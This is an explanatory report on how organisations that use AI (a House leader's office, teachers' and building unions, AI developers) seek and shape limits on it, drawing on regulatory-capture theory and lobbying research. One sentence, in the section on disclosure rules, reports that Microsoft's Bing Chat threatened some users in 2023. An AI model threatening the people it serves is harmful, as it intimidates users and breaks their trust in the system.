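# Whose Safety Rules Result When the Groups Seeking Limits on AI Also Use It

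## Which organisations both use AI and seek limits on it?

Many of the organisations that ask governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI) also build it, sell it or work with it. They include AI companies, professional bodies, trade unions, political parties and governments. An *AI adopter* is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, whether or not it builds any. A *mixed coalition* is a group of organisations seeking limits on AI, some of whose members use or sell it. This overlap matters because organisations that ask for a rule often help write it. An AI adopter may know better than an outsider where the technology fails, and may also prefer a rule that does not restrict its own use.

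The office of Hakeem Jeffries, leader of the Democrats in the US House of Representatives, became an example in November 2026. Mesa (2026) reports in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that *The Washington Sun* found the source code of a program called Caucus Pulse in a public repository. A Jeffries staffer had built it largely with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had paid the social network X for posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly belonging to House members and journalists. The program processed 114,647 posts in about six weeks. It tracked the party's factions, logged which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks, and drafted one-liners against Republicans. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, the program generated a memo advising Jeffries to pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that he avoid echoing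 the researcher, given Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

Jeffries sounded more urgent in public than the memo did. *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 13 September he called for "decisive action now" to slow the pace of development. His office said that he had not known of the program and had never used its material, and that the staffer had run a short experiment "in a personal capacity" without official resources. *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* (Walker, 2026) reports that the program's own text described its user as a research analyst in the leader's "research and writing shop", which is slightly at odds with his office's account. Still, nobody has produced evidence that the memo reached Jeffries.

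Several experts told Mesa that an office can consistently use AI and regulate it, provided it is open about the use. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further and said that members of Congress owe it to constituents to try new technologies while regulating them. The case is weak evidence that using AI changes an office's policy, because the memo gave campaign money as the reason for keeping quiet, and that money would have been there even if the staffer had never used Claude. AI companies also have a more regular way to reach lawmakers. Jeffries had set up a commission on AI in December 2025 to develop policy expertise "in partnership with the innovation community", according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025).

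### Developers, deployers and governments

AI adopters differ mainly in what they have at stake. A *developer* is an organisation that trains an AI model. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the model on others, as a hospital does when it lets software rank patients by urgency. One company can be both. Anthropic trains Claude, sells it and uses it to write its own software. In 2026 it also circulated a draft federal AI bill in Congress. *Internal use* is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including before release. A rule on AI models can therefore affect both the product a developer sells and the tools its engineers use.

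Businesses and professions that only deploy AI have a narrower interest. Political consulting is a small example. In a spring 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which Mesa cites, 49% of Democratic consultants used AI daily, compared with 64% of Republican ones. Democratic campaigns mostly used the tools internally, for drafts and data, while their candidates campaigned against the AI industry. Consultants lose nothing from a rule on how developers test their models, but a ban on AI-written campaign messages would restrict their own work.

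Governments write the rules on AI and can write separate ones for their own use. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that both chambers of the US Congress let members and staff use chatbots for official work, and that the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' information into AI tools or to use AI to make deepfakes, take personnel decisions or finalise legislation. The penalties in theory include dismissal, fines and prison, but nobody the reporters asked knew of a staffer whom either chamber had formally disciplined, and most of the staffers they interviewed did not know the rules. Congress also uses AI for substantive work. One subcommittee used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions.

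A person familiar with House operations told the reporters that Congress must keep pace with AI to oversee an executive branch that runs on it. That may well be right, and using AI products would make lawmakers better judges of them. But the people who will vote on AI rules also save working hours with those products every week.

### Unions on both sides

Unions have two separate ties to AI, because some have members who use it at work and others have members who build the data centres it runs on. The best-known example of a union whose members use AI is the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has about 1.8 million members. In July 2025 it announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, together with its largest local affiliate and three AI companies. The academy offers free training to AFT members, and the union's announcement set a target of 400,000 educators over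 five years, roughly a tenth of US teachers. The union leads the academy, but the companies pay for it. CBS News, in *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*, reports that Microsoft is providing $12.5 million of the $23 million, OpenAI $10 million over five years, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. OpenAI counts $2 million of its share as in-kind support, such as computing access and engineering help.

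The union has continued to press for limits on AI since taking the money. In May 2026, AFT president Randi Weingarten called for wide rollbacks of pupils' use of digital technology in class and for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students (Sparks, 2026, *Education Week*). In September, she wrote to the US Treasury Secretary to demand an investigation of the financial risks in the AI sector's debt-laden expansion (AFT, 2026). The union has also signed contracts on student data with Microsoft and Anthropic, and Weingarten hopes to see their safeguards "embedded in law" (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

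AI creates work for construction unions. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI. The announcement (NABTU, 2026) is mostly about apprenticeships, but it also commits the two sides to "constructive engagement around policy development" and project approvals. A labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan of OpenAI and the software company Oracle followed in April, as did an expanded training partnership with Microsoft, described in Microsoft's *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026).

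The sums behind these agreements are large. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private nonresidential construction spending excluding data centres fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026. Data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential building. An International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of the data-centre work.

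In September 2026 the IBEW and several other building unions joined OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, Blackstone's data-centre operator QTS and the Japanese investor SoftBank in the American Infrastructure Alliance, a clear example of a mixed coalition. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to work with state and local officials on standards and guardrails for data centres in 2027, and hopes in return to head off moratoriums on new construction. Its first campaigns cover seven states.

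*The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) notes that three other unions, National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants, back a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would halt data-centre construction nationwide until federal safeguards exist. The AFT does not support a national moratorium, although Weingarten appeared at the event where Sanders presented the bill. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. "One loses, the other might gain," the labour scholar Arthur Wheaton says in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

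The split affects what the movement can ask for. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, includes both camps. It presses state legislatures to stop employers from using AI to surveil workers, and to require human oversight where AI makes health-care decisions. Neither demand threatens electricians' work. Data centres benefit some affiliates and aggrieve others, and Mills Rodrigo finds the top leadership reluctant to side with the public opposition to them. *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, is more hopeful and argues that the builders' position gives them leverage to demand safety measures and job protection from AI companies. So far their agreements with the companies have mostly covered training and jobs.

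### Telling casual use from a stake

One way to decide whether an organisation belongs in this category is to ask what it or its members would lose if its proposed rule applied to it in full. The loss is likely to alter the organisation's demands only if it is large compared with the organisation's other interests. A charity that drafts its letters with a chatbot also uses AI, but it would lose only an hour or two to typing, and nobody would expect that to change what it asks of lawmakers. If every such user counted, the category would include nearly everyone and would not help explain what organisations demand.

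Jeffries's office gets a similar result to the charity. By its own figures, which Mesa reports, it spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools between January 2025 and November 2026, less than $250 a month, and it could easily give them up. Donations are a bigger tie, as Mesa also cites a count of $150,000 to Jeffries from executives at Anduril, a defence technology company. The building trades are the opposite case, because a moratorium would take away the only growing part of their market. Their preference for standards over a halt is what the test would predict, whatever they think about the safety of AI.

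The teachers' union is harder to place, and it shows why the test has to name a particular rule. Spread over five years and 1.8 million members, the companies' $23 million comes to about $2.50 per member a year, which is little for a union of that size. For the academy it is the whole announced budget. A law that barred AI companies from paying for teacher training would leave the academy looking for new money, while a law that restricts pupils' chatbots would barely touch it, since its students are teachers. The call for classroom restrictions in May therefore cost the union little. The letter to the Treasury is better evidence of independence, because an investigation could hurt the very companies that pay for the academy. (The union had an interest there as well: it gave its members' retirement savings as the reason.)

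The test identifies a motive, but it cannot show whether that motive changed anything. An organisation with a great deal to lose may still mean what it says about safety.

### From draft bill to enforcement

A demand for limits on AI must pass through several stages before it binds anyone. In the US Congress, a member introduces a bill, sometimes with wording supplied by outside groups. A committee holds hearings and amends the text. The House and the Senate each vote, agree on one version and send it to the president, who signs or vetoes it. The resulting statute often leaves the detail to an agency, which publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule that courts can strike down. The agency then investigates violations and imposes penalties, using the staff that Congress funds. An AI law may also give part of this work to a *third-party evaluator*, an outside body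 that tests a model or audits its developer. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council of national governments amend and adopt it, and a regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in every member state.

State bills follow much the same path as bills in Congress, with a governor in the president's place, and can fail at the last step. The Teamsters and their allies got a bill requiring a human driver aboard self-driving trucks through the California legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it twice (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). The *fallback* is what happens when the parties to a negotiation reach no agreement. For the Teamsters, it was the existing law on self-driving trucks. In Congress, the fallback on AI is usually that state laws stay in force, which suits some negotiators much better than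 others.

This has led to a long quarrel over *preemption*, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules on a subject. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models. NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI* reports that organised labour sharply rebuked that part of the bill. A company that sells in fifty states has an obvious reason to want a federal *ceiling*, which states may not exceed, rather than a *floor*, which they may. Unions have reason to want a floor, since the head of the AFL-CIO's technology institute sees state legislatures as the place for "actual progress".

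Preemption determines who may regulate. A *carve-out* is a clause that exempts a named group or use from a rule, such as every company below a certain size. Some carve-outs are sensible, because a duty that a large developer can meet may ruin a small one, but others exempt the case that prompted the rule.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry's own efforts turn rules or enforcement away from the public interest and towards the industry's. An industry can help write a rule, and even welcome it, without capturing it, and a rule can be weak because legislators were careless or short of votes. The American Infrastructure Alliance has said openly that it offers standards in the hope of avoiding moratoriums. To call the outcome capture, a critic would have to show both that the standards protect residents less well than the public interest requires and that the alliance's lobbying caused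 this. The alliance is aiming at rules for 2027, so there is no text to judge yet.

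## Why would an organisation ask for limits on a tool it uses?

The building unions in the American Infrastructure Alliance have an obvious reason to offer standards for data centres, since a moratorium would mean less work for their members. Other requests are harder to explain, such as a developer's request for mandatory testing that it would have to pay for. At least five motives could lie behind such a request, and each suggests something about how the rule would be worded. An organisation may well have several of these motives at once.

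### Concern, and the fear of being undercut

The simplest explanation is that the organisation sincerely wants the law to prevent harm, even if the law also restricts its own work. R Street, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and accepts that companies may share their worries. An organisation with sincere concerns should ask for rules that apply wherever the harm could arise. If a developer fears that its models could help someone build a weapon, the rule should cover its own models, including those it uses internally, and leave enforcement to a body it does not control.

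A company can also sincerely want limits but be unable to adopt them alone. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or cut corners. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with A's first and B's second.

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A cuts corners** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

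If B tests, A earns 10 by cutting corners and 8 by testing. If B cuts corners, A earns 5 by doing the same and 2 by testing. Cutting corners pays better whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both earn 5 when both could have earned 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that fines corner-cutting $4 million changes the choice. A would then earn 6 by cutting corners against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, which is less than the 8 and 2 that testing brings. Both companies test, and neither pays the fine. (Any fine above $3 million would do.)

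A company in this position wants a minimum standard for all competitors, so it should ask for a rule that binds every serious rival, including foreign ones, with penalties large enough to remove the gain from cheating. This argument depends on the payoffs, though. There is no dilemma for a law to solve if careful testing wins enough customers by itself, and the penalties do not deter a careless developer that can sell from a country beyond the law's reach.

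### Raising rivals' costs

A company may also want a rule because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the company. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take its price as given. They compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out its rivals and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require an initial loss. It can also work while the rivals stay in the market, because firms with higher costs produce less, which lets the price rise. One example in the paper is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

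The dominant firm gains if, at its present output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. In the model, the price rise works out as

ΔP = ΔMC / (1 + d / (s(1 − m)))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and m is the dominant firm's market share. The other two terms, d and s, are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, demand falls by d% and the small firms' supply rises by s%. If d is 0.5, s is 1 and m is 0.5, the price rises by half the cost increase. A rule that adds $4 a unit to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $2, and the dominant firm profits as long as the rule adds less than $2 a unit to its own costs. If customers would readily give up the product, the price hardly moves and the tactic fails.

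Many compliance costs are fixed. An audit, for example, may cost about the same no matter how many customers a company has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that earlier theory had concentrated on variable costs. Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. If both firms make 15 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, the large firm's profit falls from $1.5 billion to $1.49 billion, while the small firm's $7.5 million profit becomes a $2.5 million loss.

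The small firm may close, but the large firm would not necessarily gain. Taking over all of the small firm's customers at the same margin would bring in $7.5 million, less than the $10 million the large firm pays to comply. The large firm comes out ahead if two such rivals close, or if their departure lets it charge more.

A size threshold reverses the effect. If the rule exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays $10 million, so the rule slightly favours the small firm. A firm just over the threshold fares worst, since it pays 2% of its revenue and might have done better to stay below. A company that wants to burden small rivals should therefore oppose such an exemption, or ask for one too low to matter. Exemptions can also protect fewer firms over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier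 Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set to cover today's most advanced models will cover far more models later, eventually including those of firms that may lack the means to comply.

A company that opposes exempting its competitors from a rule may want to burden them, or it may want every company to meet the same minimum standard. If the government offered to pay for small firms' tests instead of exempting them, a company worried about corner-cutting would be satisfied, but one hoping to burden its rivals would not.

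R Street argues that AI developers have a strong motive to raise rivals' costs. It reports that five or six companies have traded the technical lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This competition gives established companies a reason to want relief, but they compete mainly with each other, and a rule that burdens start-ups does little to reduce that competition.

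### Protection from stricter laws and from lawsuits

In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) reproduces the letter. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision of the railways, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". It could also protect the railways against "hasty and crude legislation". An organisation that thinks this way will ask for visible but light duties, preferably with a clause that blocks stricter laws elsewhere.

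The US tobacco law of 2009 contains wording of this kind. It gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco, but *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critical analysis of the law, notes that the law also preempted state and local product standards, except on fire safety. New federal regulations had to consider "technical achievability" and possible demand for contraband, which gave manufacturers grounds to sue. Fire safety shows what preemption can prevent, because states had been able to require safer cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action.

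An organisation may also want the legitimacy that a regulator brings. Carpenter and Moss observe that an industry with a regulator can tell its critics that someone is already protecting the public. A more tangible benefit is legal protection. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer for inspection. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability, meaning claims for damages, when customers misuse their models. Ball openly presents this as an exchange, which could benefit the public if the certifiers are demanding. A company that supports such a rule for the legal protection would probably lose interest if legislators removed that protection but kept the duties.

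### Stigler's theory of acquired regulation

In 1971, the economist George Stigler set out a general theory of these self-interested motives in *The theory of economic regulation*.

1. The state can coerce. It can tax people and order firms to act against their wishes, which no private party may lawfully do.
2. This power is valuable to an industry. The state can pay it subsidies, keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes for its product or encourage complements, and fix prices. An industry usually prefers barriers to cash, because newcomers would share a subsidy.
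3. Most voters will not resist. They elect representatives instead of voting on each policy, and an oil import quota costs each of them too little to repay the effort of studying it.
4. Political parties need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. A legislator who refuses ten industries gains ten determined opponents, while the people whom each favour harms do not form a lasting coalition.
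5. Industries therefore acquire regulation "as a rule", and it works mainly for their benefit.

The second premise is the most relevant to AI adopters. Stigler's examples include butter producers, who want less margarine and more bread, and building unions, which used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. AI can likewise either compete with a profession or complement it. A chatbot that advises the public competes directly with the profession's members, while a program that drafts their letters makes them more productive. Stigler's theory would predict limits on the chatbot but not on the drafting program, even if both make the same mistakes.

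His best evidence came from the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States set looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the average railway haul was longer (so trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were better. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, but admitted that those results were "not robust".

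Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that public controls tend to favour them in industries with many firms. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. On that view, ordinary politics would produce an exemption for small AI developers, whatever large developers want.

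### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability as a government economist to review proposed federal regulations. He found that many regulators already knew the economics he had expected to teach them, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. Yandle explained their fear in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition for a day.

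The two groups need not meet or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers, who have money at stake, can supply resources. Regulators are content too, because a simple ban is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often when they address a broad public concern, so the presence of a bootlegger does not show that the Baptists are wrong about drink. It does suggest checking whom the law is enforced against, because a bootlegger profits only if the police close the bars and leave illegal sales alone. The equivalent in AI would be a strict duty on rivals' products with little enforcement against the supporter's own.

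In a mixed coalition, one organisation may be both bootlegger and Baptist. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle wrote that the appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but he also saw a potential bootlegger who could help set the standards for everyone else. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he had called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory explains how a rule gains enough support to pass, but it is much less help in determining whose wishes shaped the wording.

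### Objections to the self-interest account

Firms in the same industry seldom all want the same thing. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms can unite behind lower regulatory costs more easily than behind a barrier to entry, which helps some of them and hurts others. Regulators also hear from more than one side. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe how the economist Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory in 1976. In Peltzman's version, a regulator who wants political support balances consumers against industry and gives neither side everything it wants.

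Many rules also took effect despite objections from the firms they bind. Carrigan and Coglianese cite the environmental, consumer and civil-rights movements, which brought extensive regulation that industry opposed. The United States then deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to reconcile with his theory that industries acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but expected them to be rare.

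The most damaging objection is that an industry can gain from a rule without having caused it. After large textile firms met the US limits on cotton dust in factories, they stopped asking for changes. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could explain the limits' stability equally well. Stigler's evidence on truck limits is open to a similar objection. Carrigan and Coglianese report the argument that railway hauls may be longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. Looser limits there could therefore be sensible policy.

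A rule can protect the public and also entrench incumbents. Peltzman is now less critical of regulation than Stigler was. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that drug testing and bank safety rules may do good on balance, although large firms bear their costs more easily than small ones.

Companies can gain from the absence of a rule as well as from rules they help shape, so legislating less does not prevent industry influence. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the law on fraud and negligence, because large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Carpenter and Moss, however, use the term *corrosive capture* for cases in which firms weaken regulation or its enforcement against the public interest, and they count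 some uses of preemption among the likely examples.

### Evidence that can separate the motives

Public statements are nearly useless for working out why an organisation wants limits on AI, because those who fear a disaster and those who want to burden a competitor will both describe the disaster and ask for a law.

An observer can learn more from a request when the organisation could lose something by making it, as with the teachers' union's letter to the Treasury. A company gives up little or nothing by backing a bill with no chance of passing or a duty it already meets. A request is more useful as evidence when the rule would force the organisation to change its own conduct without giving it an advantage over rivals, protection from lawsuits or a way to avoid a stricter law. Even then the evidence is imperfect, because outsiders rarely know how burdensome compliance would be.

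Private documents can be more revealing, and the tobacco industry left millions of pages of them. In 1999, while cigarette makers were fighting the FDA's authority in court, an internal Philip Morris presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The company also changed its position on addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an industry memo that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". After heavy legal losses in the late 1990s, Philip Morris's leaders decided that admitting smoking was addictive would be beneficial.

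The same archives show the limits of motive as evidence. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) found that worries about regulation led Philip Morris to fund programmes to help young smokers quit. Such programmes might still help people stop smoking, even if the sponsor's motive is selfish. Researchers also had to wait for litigation to release the documents, and for most AI companies they have only leaks and public records.

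Requests for amendments are easier to find, and they concern exact words. If an organisation praises mandatory testing in public but asks a committee to delete the penalties, the request shows that it objects to the penalties. The test is whether the change would weaken protection against the harm the organisation says it fears. Some requests to narrow a bill only correct bad drafting, so the reasons given for them matter too.

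Proof of capture takes more than this. Carpenter and Moss require three things of anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Under this standard, neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture. Capture is *weak* if the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would, and *strong* if the public would do better to abolish the rule or replace it entirely. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, but do not see it as a reason to give up on regulation.

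New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", chiefly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss's closest American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, and even there they find proof of the industry's role "elusive". They accept that their standard may miss some real capture, but think false accusations are the more common error. It seems more useful to ask which of the definition's three parts the evidence supports than to seek a single verdict.

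Stigler gives the example of Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s limited trucks to a load of 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, and to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Protecting the roads is a good public reason to limit a truck's load, but stopping at a second station does not make a truck do more damage to the road. The example therefore meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard fairly well. For the third, Stigler took the law's wording as proof that the railways helped shape it. That inference is reasonable, but the standard also calls for evidence of what the railways did to get the law.

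## How does a member's own interest enter the text of a rule?

The truck limits in Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways through a few words about how many stations a truck served. Members of a mixed coalition have many chances to influence wording like this, starting before anyone has written a bill.

### Choosing the problem and supplying the draft

A coalition that influences which problems lawmakers discuss also affects which ones they leave alone. Suppose a hospital group persuades a committee that the urgent danger in medical AI is insurers' use of software to refuse claims. The committee may then never examine the software hospitals use to rank their own patients. This can happen without the group misleading anyone, since the insurers' software may well be harmful.

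For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts about how AI companies influence policy. An AI ethics researcher told them that heavy attention to text and image generation means police, military and surveillance uses are ignored. A think-tank executive thought the safety policies companies publish for themselves in effect set the agenda for regulation.

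Lawmakers rarely have time to write a technical bill themselves, so a coalition may offer them a draft. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying consists mainly of this kind of help. Earlier theories held that lobbyists change legislators' positions by trading campaign money for votes or by supplying persuasive information. Neither theory explains well why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. The theory that lobbyists trade money for votes also cannot explain why legislators seek out research groups that have no money to give.

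Hall and Deardorff propose instead that lobbyists give their allies free staff work. Legislators influence a bill by drafting it, proposing amendments and finding votes, and no office has enough staff time to do this for every issue the legislator cares about. Free help on one issue lets the office get more done on it with each hour of its own time, so the legislator does more on that issue without having changed any opinion.

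An offer of drafting help can decide which bill an office writes. Suppose an office has 40 staff hours before a deadline. It would like to write a bill on testing AI models and another on aid for displaced workers, but each would take all 40 hours, and it slightly prefers the aid bill. A developer then offers a complete draft of the testing bill, with answers to likely objections, which cuts the office's work on that bill to 15 hours. The office can now finish the testing bill and have 25 hours left for other business, so it may well put off the aid bill even though nobody has argued against it.

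Hall and Deardorff's theory is better at explaining which bills advance than what they contain. But an office that lacked the time to write a bill probably also lacks the time, and perhaps the knowledge, to check every definition in someone else's draft. Dickinson notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. The expertise is often real. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer.

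When a statute leaves the detail to an agency, officials draft a proposed rule. Before they publish it, they can usually talk privately with anyone. After publication, many US departments restrict such conversations or require a public summary of them. Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied the period before publication using government documents, a telephone survey of participants and interviews with 15 officials. Her sample covered 133 interested parties and 19 rules at seven transport agencies. Off-the-record contacts sometimes influenced the content of proposals, even after she controlled for more public forms of participation. She also found suggestive evidence that they helped get some planned rules withdrawn.

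An early success tends to last, because courts often object when a final rule goes beyond the scope of the proposal. Yackee's sample is narrow, though. All 19 rules began with a published list of questions, a step agencies do not always take, and transport regulators may not be typical.

### Words that set a rule's reach

Much of a rule's effect depends on its definitions. A hypothetical clause might read, "The developer of any model that cost more than $100 million to train must test it for dangerous abilities before release and send the results to the agency."

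A duty placed on the "developer" does not cover a hospital that buys the model. A developer would prefer the duty to fall on deployers, and a policy executive at a European think tank described that shift to Wei and colleagues as an example of what capture could look like. A coalition that includes both a developer and a hospital group cannot satisfy both with the word "developer", and may find it easier to agree on a rule for insurers. The words "before release" let a company's engineers work with an untested model for months, as long as nobody outside the company can use it.

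The $100 million threshold determines which developers have to comply, so a coalition member whose largest model cost $90 million would welcome it. The figure is also fixed. If training becomes cheaper, a model as capable as one covered today may later cost $40 million and be exempt.

A later amendment might add an exemption, such as "except models that anyone may download". Some exemptions of this kind help independent researchers, who need models they can inspect. But they would also benefit a company that publishes its models, however dangerous those models were. Another European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by defining its open-source exemption broadly and by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counted as advanced.

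Lobbyists sought small changes to the text of US health reform. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay compared lobbyists' requests in 2009 with records of who had hosted fundraising events. Among those who lobbied the committee that wrote the Affordable Care Act, lobbyists who had hosted events for its members were four times as likely to have their requests introduced as amendments. This does not prove that the money bought the amendments, because lobbyists may prefer to raise money for legislators who already agree with them. But most of the innocuous-looking phrases that McKay studied never reached the bill, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*.

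The invented clause requires the developer to submit its test results but gives the agency no power to act on them. A developer that already runs such tests would spend little to comply. The former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

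Choosing disclosure over prohibition can still be good policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulators should start with rules that help them identify and study the risks, because waiting for proof of harm makes the proof harder to get. Their example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A duty to disclose would have helped in that case. How much such a duty protects the public in the longer run depends on whether anyone is allowed to use the disclosures to restrict a product.

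### Enforcement and later changes

In the invented clause, the developer tests its own model. Legislators could assign the testing to the agency or a third-party evaluator, but an evaluator that the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. The agency also needs staff who understand the technology. Grantmakers at a technology foundation told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. They also said that breaches of old rules can go unpunished for up to ten years when enforcers don't understand what is happening online.

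A company that loses the argument over a law's wording can try again once the law is in force. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the subsidy theory to legislators' supervision of agencies. Challenging an agency takes a lot of work and brings a legislator little reward, so lobbyists do some of the work for legislators who share their view. Companies can also lobby the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs when it reviews an agency's draft. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* summarises a study by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, who found that more lobbying of that office led to more substantive changes in rules and that the process tended to favour business lobbyists. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation and has an interest in that conclusion, but the study was published independently of the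 Center.

The rule's text also affects whether anyone can tighten it later. If the statute fixes the threshold at $100 million, only the legislature can lower it. If the statute lets the agency revise the threshold, the agency can lower it as training gets cheaper, though it could also raise it under pressure. Preemption removes another way to tighten the rule.

None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought AI companies were trying to capture the structure of regulatory institutions. This finding offers limited reassurance because the interviews took place in early 2024, when regulators had hardly any rules on general-purpose AI to enforce.

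### What experts and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with people at US universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, and four interviews were with experts from the EU or the UK. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. They named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence through academia in 10, and companies' control of information in nine.

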